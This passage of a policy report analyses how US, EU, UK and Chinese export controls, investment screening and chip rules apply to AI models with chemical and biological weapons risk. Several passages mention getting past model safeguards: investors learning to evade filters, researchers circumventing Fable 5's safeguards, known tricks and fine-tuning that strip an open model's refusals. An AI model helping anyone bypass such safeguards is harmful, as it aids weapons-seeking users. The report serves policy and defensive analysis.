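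The European Union replaced its 2019 screening law with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026). Every member state must now have a screening system and require prior approval for investments in a common set of sensitive sectors. This is a smaller change than it sounds because 26 of the 27 members already had a system and Cyprus's was due to start in April, as Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation* notes.

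According to A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, the new law's AI coverage focuses on general-purpose models that are suitable for defence or space uses, or that carry "systemic risk" as the EU's AI Act defines it. The AI Act presumes systemic risk once training passes 10^25 operations, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The Act's preamble mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A leading chatbot would therefore probably be covered because of its capabilities and size, whether or not its weights were on an export list. A small biological design tool probably wouldn't be, unless it counted as a listed dual-use item.

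| | United States (CFIUS) | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What makes an AI firm's deal subject to mandatory filing | Listed technology that the investor would need a licence to receive, or a large foreign-government stake | Work on AI for a few named uses | General-purpose models with systemic risk, or with defence or space uses |
| What makes a biotechnology firm's deal subject to it | The same test, which many listed agents meet | Work on synthetic biology | Listed dual-use items |
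| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | In force, but most duties apply from January 2028 |

The EU's rules start late because governments have a transition period to change their own laws. Most of the rules begin to apply on 17 January 2028, according to MLex's *Investment screening rules published in EU Official Journal* (2026). National authorities will then have 45 days for a first review. They will also be able to examine some deals outside the mandatory sectors for at least 15 months after closing, according to Romania Insider's *The European Union strengthens FDI screening*.

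### Reviews of AI and biotechnology companies

CFIUS rarely discusses its cases, but a few have become public. In 2017 iCarbonX, a Chinese company that combines AI with biological data, bought a majority stake in PatientsLikeMe, an American website where people share information about their illnesses. CFIUS later forced iCarbonX to sell its stake, and the US insurer UnitedHealth bought PatientsLikeMe in 2019. The concern was the patients' data, although large collections of biological data can also help train design tools.

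In 2023 CFIUS made a venture fund backed by the Saudi state oil company sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian start-up that designed AI chips. The fund held only a minority stake in a small company, so the case shows that CFIUS will act on AI investments that fall well short of a takeover.

In July 2022, in the first deal they blocked under the UK Act, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company because the technology could have military uses. The Act covers assets and intellectual property as well as shares, whereas CFIUS generally can't review a licence unless it comes with part of a business. This power is useful for AI because, if a British university agreed to license the weights of an unpublished biological model to a foreign company, ministers could block the licence without having to show that the weights were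 on a control list.

No public case has depended on a model's ability to help with CBRN weapons. These examples are evidence that governments use their powers against AI and biotechnology deals, but they don't show whether officials would recognise a dangerous model during a review.

### How well review fits the weapons risk

A hostile government can already get a model's ordinary answers by buying a subscription. Owning part of the developer could also give it a copy of the weights, a version of the model without safeguards, unpublished biological data or conversations with the engineers. Even a minority investor with access to technical information might learn how the safety filters work and how to get past them. Investment review is well suited to this danger because CFIUS can act before the investor gets anything, without waiting for suspicious behaviour.

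Foreign investment review does not cover most other routes to a weapon. CFIUS has no power over the ten million users of a hosted model, because customers aren't investors, and it receives no notice of a theft. It can't stop a developer with only American owners from releasing a model. Downloading published weights doesn't involve a transaction, which is the gap that Massey identified. A foreign company can also hire an AI developer's engineers away one at a time, although export controls restrict what they can tell their new employer.

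Foreign investment review can stop mainly states and companies close to them, since a lone attacker doesn't buy shares in an AI company. States are also the most capable users of a biological design tool, so stopping one could matter a great deal. But a state that is blocked from buying the company may still try to steal its model weights.

### Security terms by agreement

CFIUS can use a mitigation agreement to allow an investment subject to conditions. Suppose a foreign investor wants 8% of an American chatbot developer and a board seat, and the developer is within CFIUS's jurisdiction because of its health data. CFIUS could require that the model weights stay in the United States, that nobody connected with the investor can access them or read unpublished biology test results, and that an outside monitor checks the access records. The developer would have to report any breach quickly.

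CFIUS could approve a foreign investment in an AI company on agreed terms, without new legislation from Congress. Officials could fit the terms to the company's computers and staff, and they wouldn't have to decide whether model weights are software or technology. The companies have a strong reason to agree because they want the deal to close. CFIUS can also enforce the terms. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data, in breach of an agreement it had signed in 2018.

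Critics can fairly call this regulation by private deal. The agreements are normally confidential, so other developers can't learn from them and outsiders can't judge whether they are strict enough. Two companies with equally dangerous models may have very different duties because only one took foreign money. A company that urgently needs the money may also accept terms that officials could not have imposed by regulation. Lutnick's June settlement with Anthropic raised a similar problem, since Anthropic accepted commitments in return for ending an order that no court had tested.

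By statute, CFIUS may impose conditions only to address a national security risk that arises from the transaction. A condition that bars the foreign investor from accessing the model weights clearly meets that test. A requirement that the developer block toxin questions from all its users probably doesn't, because those users would pose the same risk without the investment.

Software is also hard to monitor. CFIUS spent years negotiating an agreement with TikTok's Chinese owner under which the US company Oracle would inspect the app's source code. The government rejected the agreement, and later told a court that the code ran to about two billion lines and would take Oracle an estimated three years to review. Congress instead passed a law in 2024 requiring a sale. For an AI model, checking who has opened the file of weights is much simpler than reviewing TikTok's code, but checking what each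 new version can do is not much simpler.

The Trump administration has become more sceptical of long-running mitigation agreements, and its February 2025 investment policy favours concrete steps that a company can finish within a set time. A company can build a secure facility for its model weights by a deadline, but it has to keep guarding them for as long as they would be useful to someone else. CFIUS should keep using mitigation agreements to require that protection. Duties that every developer ought to have, such as testing for weapons-related abilities before release, belong in a public rule that applies regardless of who owns the company.

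## When several countries' and agencies' rules apply at once

An AI developer that has agreed security terms with CFIUS may still need a licence from BIS to show a foreign colleague a transcript, and another from the German authorities to send a finished model from Munich to Singapore. US agencies have mostly divided responsibility among themselves, so a firm's main difficulty within the United States is finding out which agency's rule applies. Governments have not divided responsibility with one another, so a firm whose model passes through several countries may have to comply with every country's rules.

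### Whose rule governs inside the United States

Suppose a US biodefence firm keeps live anthrax bacteria, which are a select agent, and uses an AI model in its research. The health and agriculture departments both regulate anthrax, because it infects people and livestock, but the firm can register with either one. If the model writes an unpublished method for producing ordinary anthrax, that method is probably technology under the EAR. If the method is for a strain modified for military use, it probably falls to the State Department under the ITAR. The Energy Department would be involved only if the firm asked the model about nuclear weapons or nuclear materials.

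The EAR exclude information that another agency, such as State or Energy, controls exclusively, so a piece of technical information normally has only one export regulator. Other laws can still apply. Treasury sanctions, for example, could stop the firm from selling the model's services in Iran even if none of its answers were on a control list.

BIS tells exporters to check the ITAR's list of military items first and the dual-use list second. A firm that still can't tell whether State or Commerce has jurisdiction can ask State for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, which State makes after consulting the Defense and Commerce departments. BIS will classify an item on request, but its classification doesn't establish that the EAR apply, so a firm that asks only BIS could get an ECCN for something State controls.

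| What the firm needs to know | Whom it asks | Official time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does State or Commerce have jurisdiction? | State Department | None, but the firm can ask for faster handling after 45 days |
| Which dual-use entry covers the item? | BIS | 14 days |
| Does a planned activity need a licence? | BIS, for an advisory opinion | 30 days |
| Can a licensed export go ahead? | BIS, which consults Defense, State and Energy | 90 days, unless the case goes to the president |

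The 90-day clock can stop while officials wait for more information from the applicant. Nuclear assistance under Part 810 has its own procedure, in which the Energy Department must get the State Department's agreement and consult Commerce, Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

These procedures suit a fixed item such as a pump or a blueprint, but a ruling on one transcript doesn't cover the model's next answer if that answer adds a new detail. The firm's best option is probably to submit a dozen representative transcripts and use the rulings to set its filters, although it would still be taking a risk on every answer that differs from the samples. If even one paragraph out of twenty in a transcript contains ITAR data, the firm needs State's authorisation to share the transcript with a foreign colleague, unless it cuts that paragraph first.

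A firm can also break one department's rules by being too careful about another's. US law limits when employers can discriminate by citizenship status, and the Justice Department doesn't accept export controls as a general excuse for doing so. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the department's claim that the company's export checks had put unnecessary demands on permanent residents. An AI developer that reserved all its safety jobs for US citizens as a precaution could face a similar claim.

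### Why common lists change slowly

Governments reduce conflicts between their rules by agreeing on common control lists. The Australia Group does this for chemical and biological items, and the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do it for conventional arms and other dual-use goods. Neither group issues licences or can punish a member. Each government puts the agreed entries into its own law and decides its own licence applications. Australia Group members promise to consult one another before approving an export that another member has refused, to make it harder for a buyer to get the item from another country.

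Both groups need consensus, so one member can block a new entry. This is a serious obstacle in Wassenaar because Russia is a member. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some members have worked around the deadlock by adopting the same controls separately. In September 2024 the United States added entries on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, and exempted many exports to countries with equivalent rules. The EU added similar entries to its own list a year later.

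Software controls are hard to write even when members agree. In 2013 Wassenaar adopted controls on tools connected with "intrusion software", which can break into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their defensive work, so the members revised it in 2017, and BIS didn't issue its rule until October 2021. An entry for AI models would have the same difficulty separating harmful uses from ordinary ones.

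The Australia Group has done better with a narrow subject. BIS proposed its control on software for DNA synthesisers and assemblers in November 2020, the group adopted it in 2021, and BIS put it into US law in October 2021. Russia isn't a member, which makes agreement easier. An entry for models built or fine-tuned specifically to design listed pathogens would be a natural extension of this control. But China belongs to neither group, so the entry would bind Chinese developers only if Beijing chose to copy it.

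Neither group appears to have agreed on an entry for model weights by early December 2026. The US entry, ECCN 4E091, was a national measure, so deleting it left no common rule. SIPRI suggests that Wassenaar or the EU add entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, and that governments publish their interpretations of the "required" and "specially designed" tests. Published interpretations would probably help sooner, because a government can issue them without anyone else's consent.

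Joint testing may also be easier to arrange than a joint list. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers published a shared assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its release. The testers assessed its hacking abilities, not its knowledge of biology, but the same two bodies could also test what models know about listed toxins. Even if governments agreed on the results, they would still have to agree on what to restrict.

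### The European and British catch-alls

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 applies in all 27 member states, though national authorities issue the licences. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the authority has told it that the item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. An exporter that becomes aware of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Under the US rule, by contrast, knowledge alone creates the licence requirement. Neither the EU nor the British list of weapons includes radiological weapons, so these catch-all rules, like the American ones, do not seem to cover help with a dirty bomb.

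The regulation doesn't define "aware". In 2024 guidance on a related rule for surveillance exports, the European Commission said that the word implies positive knowledge, not just a possibility of misuse, and that exporters must take steps to inform themselves. On that reading, a European chatbot provider with ten million users would have no duty to notify anyone just because one user might want a weapon. Member states can also require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion, so two providers with the same evidence could have different duties in different countries.

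The EU definition of an export covers weights more clearly than the American one does. It includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU, so putting a file where a customer in Kenya can download it counts as an export. A government might argue that a hosted model is also software made available abroad. The provider could reply that the customer uses the software but never receives it. The question matters only if the model is on a control list or the catch-all applies.

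The rules on technical assistance fit hosted models better, because the definition covers instruction and advice given by electronic means. If a Belgian company learned that a foreign customer was using its chatbot to set up listed laboratory equipment for a biological weapon, the company would have to notify the authorities. But the common EU rule covers only assistance related to listed items. If the equipment were unlisted, the duty to notify would depend on whether Belgium had extended the rule.

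Great Britain has its own version of these controls, while the EU regulation still applies in Northern Ireland. A British exporter of an unlisted item needs a licence if the government has warned it about a weapons use, if it is aware of one, or if it has grounds to suspect one. An exporter that only has grounds for suspicion can go ahead without a licence if it makes all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that the item won't be used that way. This gives a careful provider some credit for investigating, which the US knowledge test doesn't clearly do. British controls on technical assistance for such weapons also aren't limited to listed items, so they would close the gap in the Belgian company's case.

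Neither the EU nor Britain has a general equivalent of the US deemed-export rule. A Chinese engineer who lives in Munich can usually read controlled files there without an export licence, although emailing them to Shanghai would be an export. The EU rule on technical assistance covers help given to residents of other countries who are temporarily in the EU, but only when the help is linked to weapons or another listed military use. Britain vets many foreign students and researchers before they start work in sensitive subjects.

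### China's Announcement No. 48

China has gone further than the United States or Europe in writing AI models into its export lists. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft excludes AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

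The journalist 荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that a large model would need a licence if it met any one of several tests, such as training with at least 10^26 operations, having at least two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) or ranking among the world's ten most capable models. BIS used the same 10^26 figure in ECCN 4E091, which it deleted a month later.

The other two tests cover some models that a limit on computing power might miss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size limit, but 荣 counts it among the global top ten. The draft controls exempt it because DeepSeek has already published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the size limit, and Baidu has not published its weights, so it is not exempt. Like the old American threshold, these tests do not measure whether a model can help with a weapon.

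*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would also control models of any size based on their training data, banning exports of those trained on China's "core data" and restricting exports of those trained on "important data". Both are categories in Chinese data-security law. This approach has some promise for biology, where a developer's choice of training data may reveal more about a model's purpose than its size does.

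The ministry's spokesperson explained the reasons for the draft in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a text from the state broadcaster CCTV. The main security concern about AI was that software that writes malicious code might reach non-state actors or "malicious entities". The spokesperson did not mention weapons of mass destruction. But the biomedical part of the draft would ban exports of certain pathogen technology outright, partly for biosecurity reasons. If the final entry covers information about pathogens broadly enough, it could do more to address biological weapons than all 23 AI entries.

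The spokesperson also answered a question that the June 2026 order to Anthropic left unsettled in the United States, saying that under the Chinese draft, serving foreign customers through an app, a website or a programming interface isn't an export of the model. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, though a company that uses its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. Publishing a restricted model's weights would also qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as a company files. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin (财新网), confirms that this would apply to future open releases, while past ones stay outside the controls. The rule would therefore give Beijing a chance to stop a release without placing much burden on those it approves of.

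The announcement's registration requirement took effect on 16 October, before public comments closed on 15 November. Companies must register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner or license it for use abroad, and also if control of the technology's owner passes to a foreign entity. They must state who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. The requirement covers transfers that had already begun, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

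Within a week, a social media account affiliated with CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. If the wording is accurate, registration may already serve partly as permission, although the ministry had presented it as a way to gather information.

The duty to register a change of control came after the case of Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore. As 荣 recounts, Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese officials opened an investigation within two weeks. They prohibited the purchase in April 2026, exercising control over Manus's technology even though its headquarters had moved. Manus said in August that the deal was over.

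China has also claimed power over trade between other countries. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes an October 2025 rule that required foreign companies to get Chinese licences to send certain rare-earth items from one foreign country to another. A month later, Beijing suspended the rule until 10 November 2026, according to Chambers Global Practice Guides' *International Trade*. Announcement No. 48 looks narrower, since the spokesperson said the central question was whether restricted technology leaves China.

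### One model in three places

Suppose a California company trains a large general-purpose model and keeps the weights private. It sends a copy to its subsidiary in Munich, where a team that includes two Chinese nationals fine-tunes it for vaccine research. The subsidiary then installs the finished model in a data centre in Singapore that serves customers across Asia. Nobody involved knows of any weapons project.

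| Step | US law | EU and German law | Other law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights go to Munich | An export, but no licence for an unlisted model | No export from the EU | None |
| Chinese engineers fine-tune them | Possibly a re-export to China, but no licence for an unlisted model | No export while the work stays in the EU | No Chinese registration if no technology comes from China |
| Finished weights go to Singapore | A re-export if the model is still subject to the EAR | An export, but no licence for an unlisted model | Singapore's controls apply to later transfers |
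| Customers use the model | Disputed since the June order | Relevant if Munich staff give technical help | Singapore's catch-all applies if there is a link to weapons |

On these facts the company probably needs no licence. That changes if the team fine-tunes the model only on the parent company's unpublished records of producing a listed toxin. The records are American technology, and showing them to the Chinese engineers in Munich would need a BIS licence unless an exception applied. An engineer with permanent residence in Germany might count as German, so BIS could treat two of these engineers differently. German law would require no licence for either of them, but sending the fine-tuned weights to Singapore would probably need one from the German export office, and perhaps a second from BIS.

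If the records came from a German laboratory instead, BIS would normally have no jurisdiction over them in Munich. It might still claim jurisdiction over the finished model, because most of the weights came from California. Foreign products generally fall under the EAR when controlled American content makes up more than 25% of their value, and only content that needs a licence for the destination counts as controlled. If the original model is worth $95 million and the fine-tuning adds $5 million, the product is 95% American, but its controlled share is zero because an unlisted model normally needs no licence for Singapore.

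BIS wrote that rule for products with American parts. It is unclear whether a fine-tuned model is a new German product or the original American one with small changes. If it is still the American one, the chemical and biological catch-all applies when it is sent to Singapore and when it is passed to any later buyer. If it is a new product, BIS would have to rely mainly on its rule about services by US persons, which would cover the parent company and any Americans on the Singapore staff.

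The last step is the hardest to predict. Mayer Brown notes that BIS's novel claim in June covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. Under that claim, a Singaporean who used the model on a server in Singapore could need US permission. China Trade News (2026) similarly warned Chinese companies in February that a firm's location doesn't decide whether US controls apply, and that regulators were moving towards controlling remote access.

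The California company can usually comply with overlapping rules by following the strictest one and applying for every licence required. That doesn't work if one country forbids what another requires. A 2021 Chinese law bars organisations from carrying out foreign governments' discriminatory restrictions against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets those harmed sue. If BIS ordered the company to cut off a Chinese customer, its Shanghai office could be sued for obeying. Taking the two Chinese engineers off the Munich team as a precaution might also lead to a discrimination claim in Germany.

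### Allies that depend on access

Most governments have no frontier developer and can do little about these decisions. When their businesses suddenly lost Anthropic's models in June, they saw how quickly a US order could affect them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to such models is now a privilege that the United States and China, the "producer states", can withdraw in days, even from allies. These two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. The cost of training a leading model also grows 2 to 3.5 times each year, so even at the lower rate a national project's budget would have to quadruple in two years.

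Woodward and Rogoyski worry mainly about cyber defence, and they see the danger as a future one because basic security failings still explain most successful break-ins. The same dependence could affect protection against biological weapons. If a British DNA supplier used an American model to help its experts review suspicious orders, an overnight shutdown could leave it with a backlog of unchecked sequences.

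They recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and pool resources with their neighbours. They also recommend using open-weight models, but warned in August that this safeguard was politically exposed. China's announcement two months later supports the warning. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it could. If it did, an ally could keep running a model it had already downloaded but might never get the next version.

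Both producer states have replied by offering easier access. The Commerce Department invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI products for export by 30 June 2026, the same day it withdrew the order to Anthropic. According to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Calls AI Wizards to Export American Brainpower Globally* (2026), the chosen packages may get priority in licence reviews, introductions to foreign governments and help finding finance. China's spokesperson said that most AI technology would remain free to export, that the draft wasn't aimed at any country, and that members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation would get extra help.

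Faster licences help a buyer who is waiting for a product, but they don't protect one who already depends on it. Neither government is likely to promise that it will never cut off a dangerous model. The United States could more realistically promise its allies that, except in an emergency, it will give notice and restrict only the dangerous subjects. Under such an agreement, if there were a problem with a model's answers about toxins, the provider would block those answers for unvetted users, and a hospital in Toronto would keep the rest of the service.

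## Can the rules be enforced?

If the United States promised its allies to restrict only the dangerous subjects, officials would need a way to check that providers were blocking them. Every rule on model weights and answers also requires a way to check compliance.

### Exports that never reach a customs desk

Sending model weights abroad may leave no record except a line in the company's own server log, whereas shipping a fermenter involves a customs declaration, a freight bill and a crate that an officer can open. BIS will usually learn of a transfer of weights only if someone at the company reports it or investigators already have a reason to demand the records.

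Some people export controlled technology without knowing it. SIPRI warns that companies and researchers may not realise that export controls apply to their models or training data. Suppose a graduate student in Boston fine-tunes a protein model on a laboratory's unpublished records of producing a listed toxin, moves home to Brazil and downloads the model from the laboratory's shared drive. Nobody has sold or shipped anything, and the university's export office may never have heard of the project.

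The largest models are easier to guard. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model fill 2.8 terabytes and would take more than six hours to send at one gigabit per second. A developer's security team can set an alarm for a transfer that large. A small biological model might take seconds to send and look like any other attachment. The specialised models that fell below ECCN 4E091's computing threshold are therefore also the easiest to move unnoticed.

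A provider may have a complete record of a hosted model's answers, but someone has to keep and search the logs. Just Security notes that policymakers have largely not addressed the export status of AI outputs, so providers have no official standard for which records to keep. A person who runs an open-weight model at home has only the logs they choose to save.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS is small for the amount of trade it oversees. In fiscal year 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. Only about a dozen of its export control officers were stationed abroad in 2024. These officers visit foreign buyers to check that American goods are where they should be. A visit can confirm the location of a machine tool, but it can't rule out that someone has copied a file.

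In fiscal year 2023, BIS handled about 38,000 licence applications in an average of 38 days and denied about 2% of them. The wait has since become less predictable. In August 2025 a US official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years.

BIS can impose a civil fine of up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Chatbot subscriptions cost little, so the fixed amount would matter more for AI. If ten answers about a listed toxin got past a provider's filter and BIS treated each as a violation, the maximum fine would be about $3.75 million, which OpenAI could afford but which could put a start-up out of business.

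The biggest recent cases concerned hardware and chip-design tools. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over hard drives it sold to the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Investigators in that case could seize chips as evidence.

As of early December 2026, no public BIS penalty or federal prosecution appears to have involved an AI model's help with a CBRN weapon. The June order to Anthropic is the best-known export action involving a model, but it wasn't a penalty and wasn't based on the weapons catch-alls.

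The closest precedent may be the case of Cadence Design Systems, a California company that pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay about $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold chip-design hardware and software that went to China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had restricted exports to the university in 2015 because officials believed its supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Prosecutors had good written evidence, including an email in which a sales manager told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters.

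That case shows the United States can punish a software exporter that helps a customer linked to nuclear weapons. But the sales ran from 2015 to 2021, and the penalty came four years after they ended. Such a case may still deter a company with American offices and a reputation to protect. It would do little to contain a dangerous model, because rivals may have matched or overtaken the model long before the case ended.

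### What a developer loses by publishing weights

When the Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter and applied it to every user at once. A developer that has published its weights can't do that. It can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says people can share copies of a model's weights and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that users can get past built-in safeguards through further training as well as clever prompts.

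Governments get some warning because open models usually trail the best closed ones. UK AISI, using outside data, estimates the general gap at four to eight months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability.

Anthropic published its finding about Mythos 5.1 and known weapons on 1 September 2026. If the gap in biology is similar, an open model with comparable abilities might appear between January and May 2027, several months before the new federal policy on DNA screening takes full effect. This estimate is rough because nobody has published a measurement of the gap in weapons-related ability.

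Specialised biological tools may give no warning, because many are open from the start. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open, which is about one in seven of the highest-performing tools. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. A tool with high misuse potential isn't necessarily enough to make a weapon. Still, an agency trying to control these tools through their providers would often have no provider to contact.

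### Government tests of open models

The most relevant public test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June, four days after the order to Anthropic. The US government's testers downloaded the weights and ran it on their own servers. They thought it was probably the most capable open model at the time, with overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

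CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models but far more than the American models in the test, and its answers contained more relevant detail. Publicly known tricks for bypassing its safeguards often made the answers less detailed.

CAISI measured how willing the models were to answer and how much detail they gave, but didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some of the extra detail may have been wrong. The American models also had the safeguards that ordinary customers face. But CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its own refusals intact, and describes the result as a lower bound because people can remove those refusals from open weights.

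On CAISI's general science tests, GLM-5.2 got 74.5% of difficult physics, chemistry and biology problems right, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which suggests that it isn't far behind them in scientific knowledge. The gap was much wider on a test of hacking skill, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. A government that judged open models mainly by their hacking ability could therefore underestimate their ability in chemistry and biology. But none of these tests measures whether GLM-5.2 could guide someone through making a weapon. CAISI could test that more directly by removing the model's refusals and having experts with security clearances mark its answers.

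### Kimi K3 and the limits of US law

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Between those dates, British and American testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Neither the British nor the American government appears to have published results on the model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons.

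Both governments knew that the weights were coming, but even a worse result wouldn't have given the US government the power to stop the release. Moonshot is a foreign company and was publishing its own model from abroad. ECCN 4E091 didn't cover open weights even before BIS deleted it. Even if BIS could show that the EAR applied to Kimi K3, the exclusion for published material would probably exempt the weights.

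US officials have other ways to put pressure on Moonshot. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that in late July the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. That list mainly restricts what others may send to a company. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but it wouldn't make it illegal for someone in the US to download Kimi K3. It also wouldn't affect a foreign weapons programme that already had the model.

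Moonshot's licence gives regulators a little more help. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that anyone may use, modify and distribute the model, but certain businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Those businesses are identifiable, and some may be American. The extra conditions don't apply to internal use, so a group that ran the model only for itself wouldn't have to contact Moonshot.

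The US government doesn't have a clear picture of who uses such models, even within the United States. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models had already spread widely through the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". An inventory of that kind could help hospitals and power companies find insecure software, but a person planning an attack would be unlikely to register for it.

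The United States also makes little use of the power it might have over American developers. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the administration's voluntary safety review for new frontier models exempted open-weight models from US companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That seems right for weapons risks. Review before release matters more for open models than for hosted ones, because a hosted model's developer can still fix a problem that reviewers miss.

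### Where controls can still work after release

Khawam argued in September that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers have lost control of them, but "only at the right chokepoints". Controls are most promising where a person or company that US officials can identify still has to act, such as by selling access to the model or supplying the chips that run it.

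| Point of control | Whom BIS could act against | Existing US rule | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling access to an open model | An American hosting company | Rule on services by US persons; is-informed letters | Foreign hosts and private computers |
| Adapting the model in secret | A US company that keeps its version private | Catch-all controls on sending the new file abroad | BIS must show knowledge or send a letter first |
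| Giving expert help | An American consultant or engineer | Rule on services by US persons | Foreign experts |
| Supplying large amounts of computing | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | The rule of 19 November 2026 | A finished model needs few chips |

Hosting companies are probably the most useful of these. Most people don't own the equipment to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so they need to rent it or use a hosted service. If a foreign customer asked an American host for repeated help with a toxin, BIS could send the host a letter as readily as it could send one to Anthropic. The host could also put its own filter around the model, regardless of what Moonshot had built in. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments drop export controls that don't work, but it also says that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

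The most dangerous version of an open model may be one that someone has adapted privately. If an American company fine-tuned Kimi K3 on its own records of producing a listed toxin, the resulting file would be new and unpublished, and the exclusion for published material wouldn't cover what the company had added. BIS would still have to find out that the file existed, and for that it would again depend on logs and informants.

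None of these controls covers a capable person who runs the model privately and works alone, which leaves only the police and controls on materials.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule applies wherever the data centre is and covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

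According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. BIS combines the totals of data centres that work as one system. The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre in Kuala Lumpur bought its chips for local customers and later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it would need a licence first.

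Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content doesn't apply to products that contain American chips.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States don't need one if the required reports are made. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. That threat may matter more than inspections, because local governments have police and company records that BIS lacks.

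The rule will add to BIS's workload, although BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. BIS officials must judge licence applications from data centres around the world and work out who ultimately owns the data centres' customers. Lawsuits are also possible, because Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

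### What limiting computing does for weapons risk

BIS justifies the rule partly by the risk of weapons of mass destruction. The rule should make it harder for a Chinese company to train a leading model on rented chips. At peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the former ECCN 4E091.

The limit is much less of an obstacle for smaller models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. With 760 such chips, the same training would take about five months. Training RoseTTAFold on those chips would take less than eight hours, even using the generous estimate of the compute it required.

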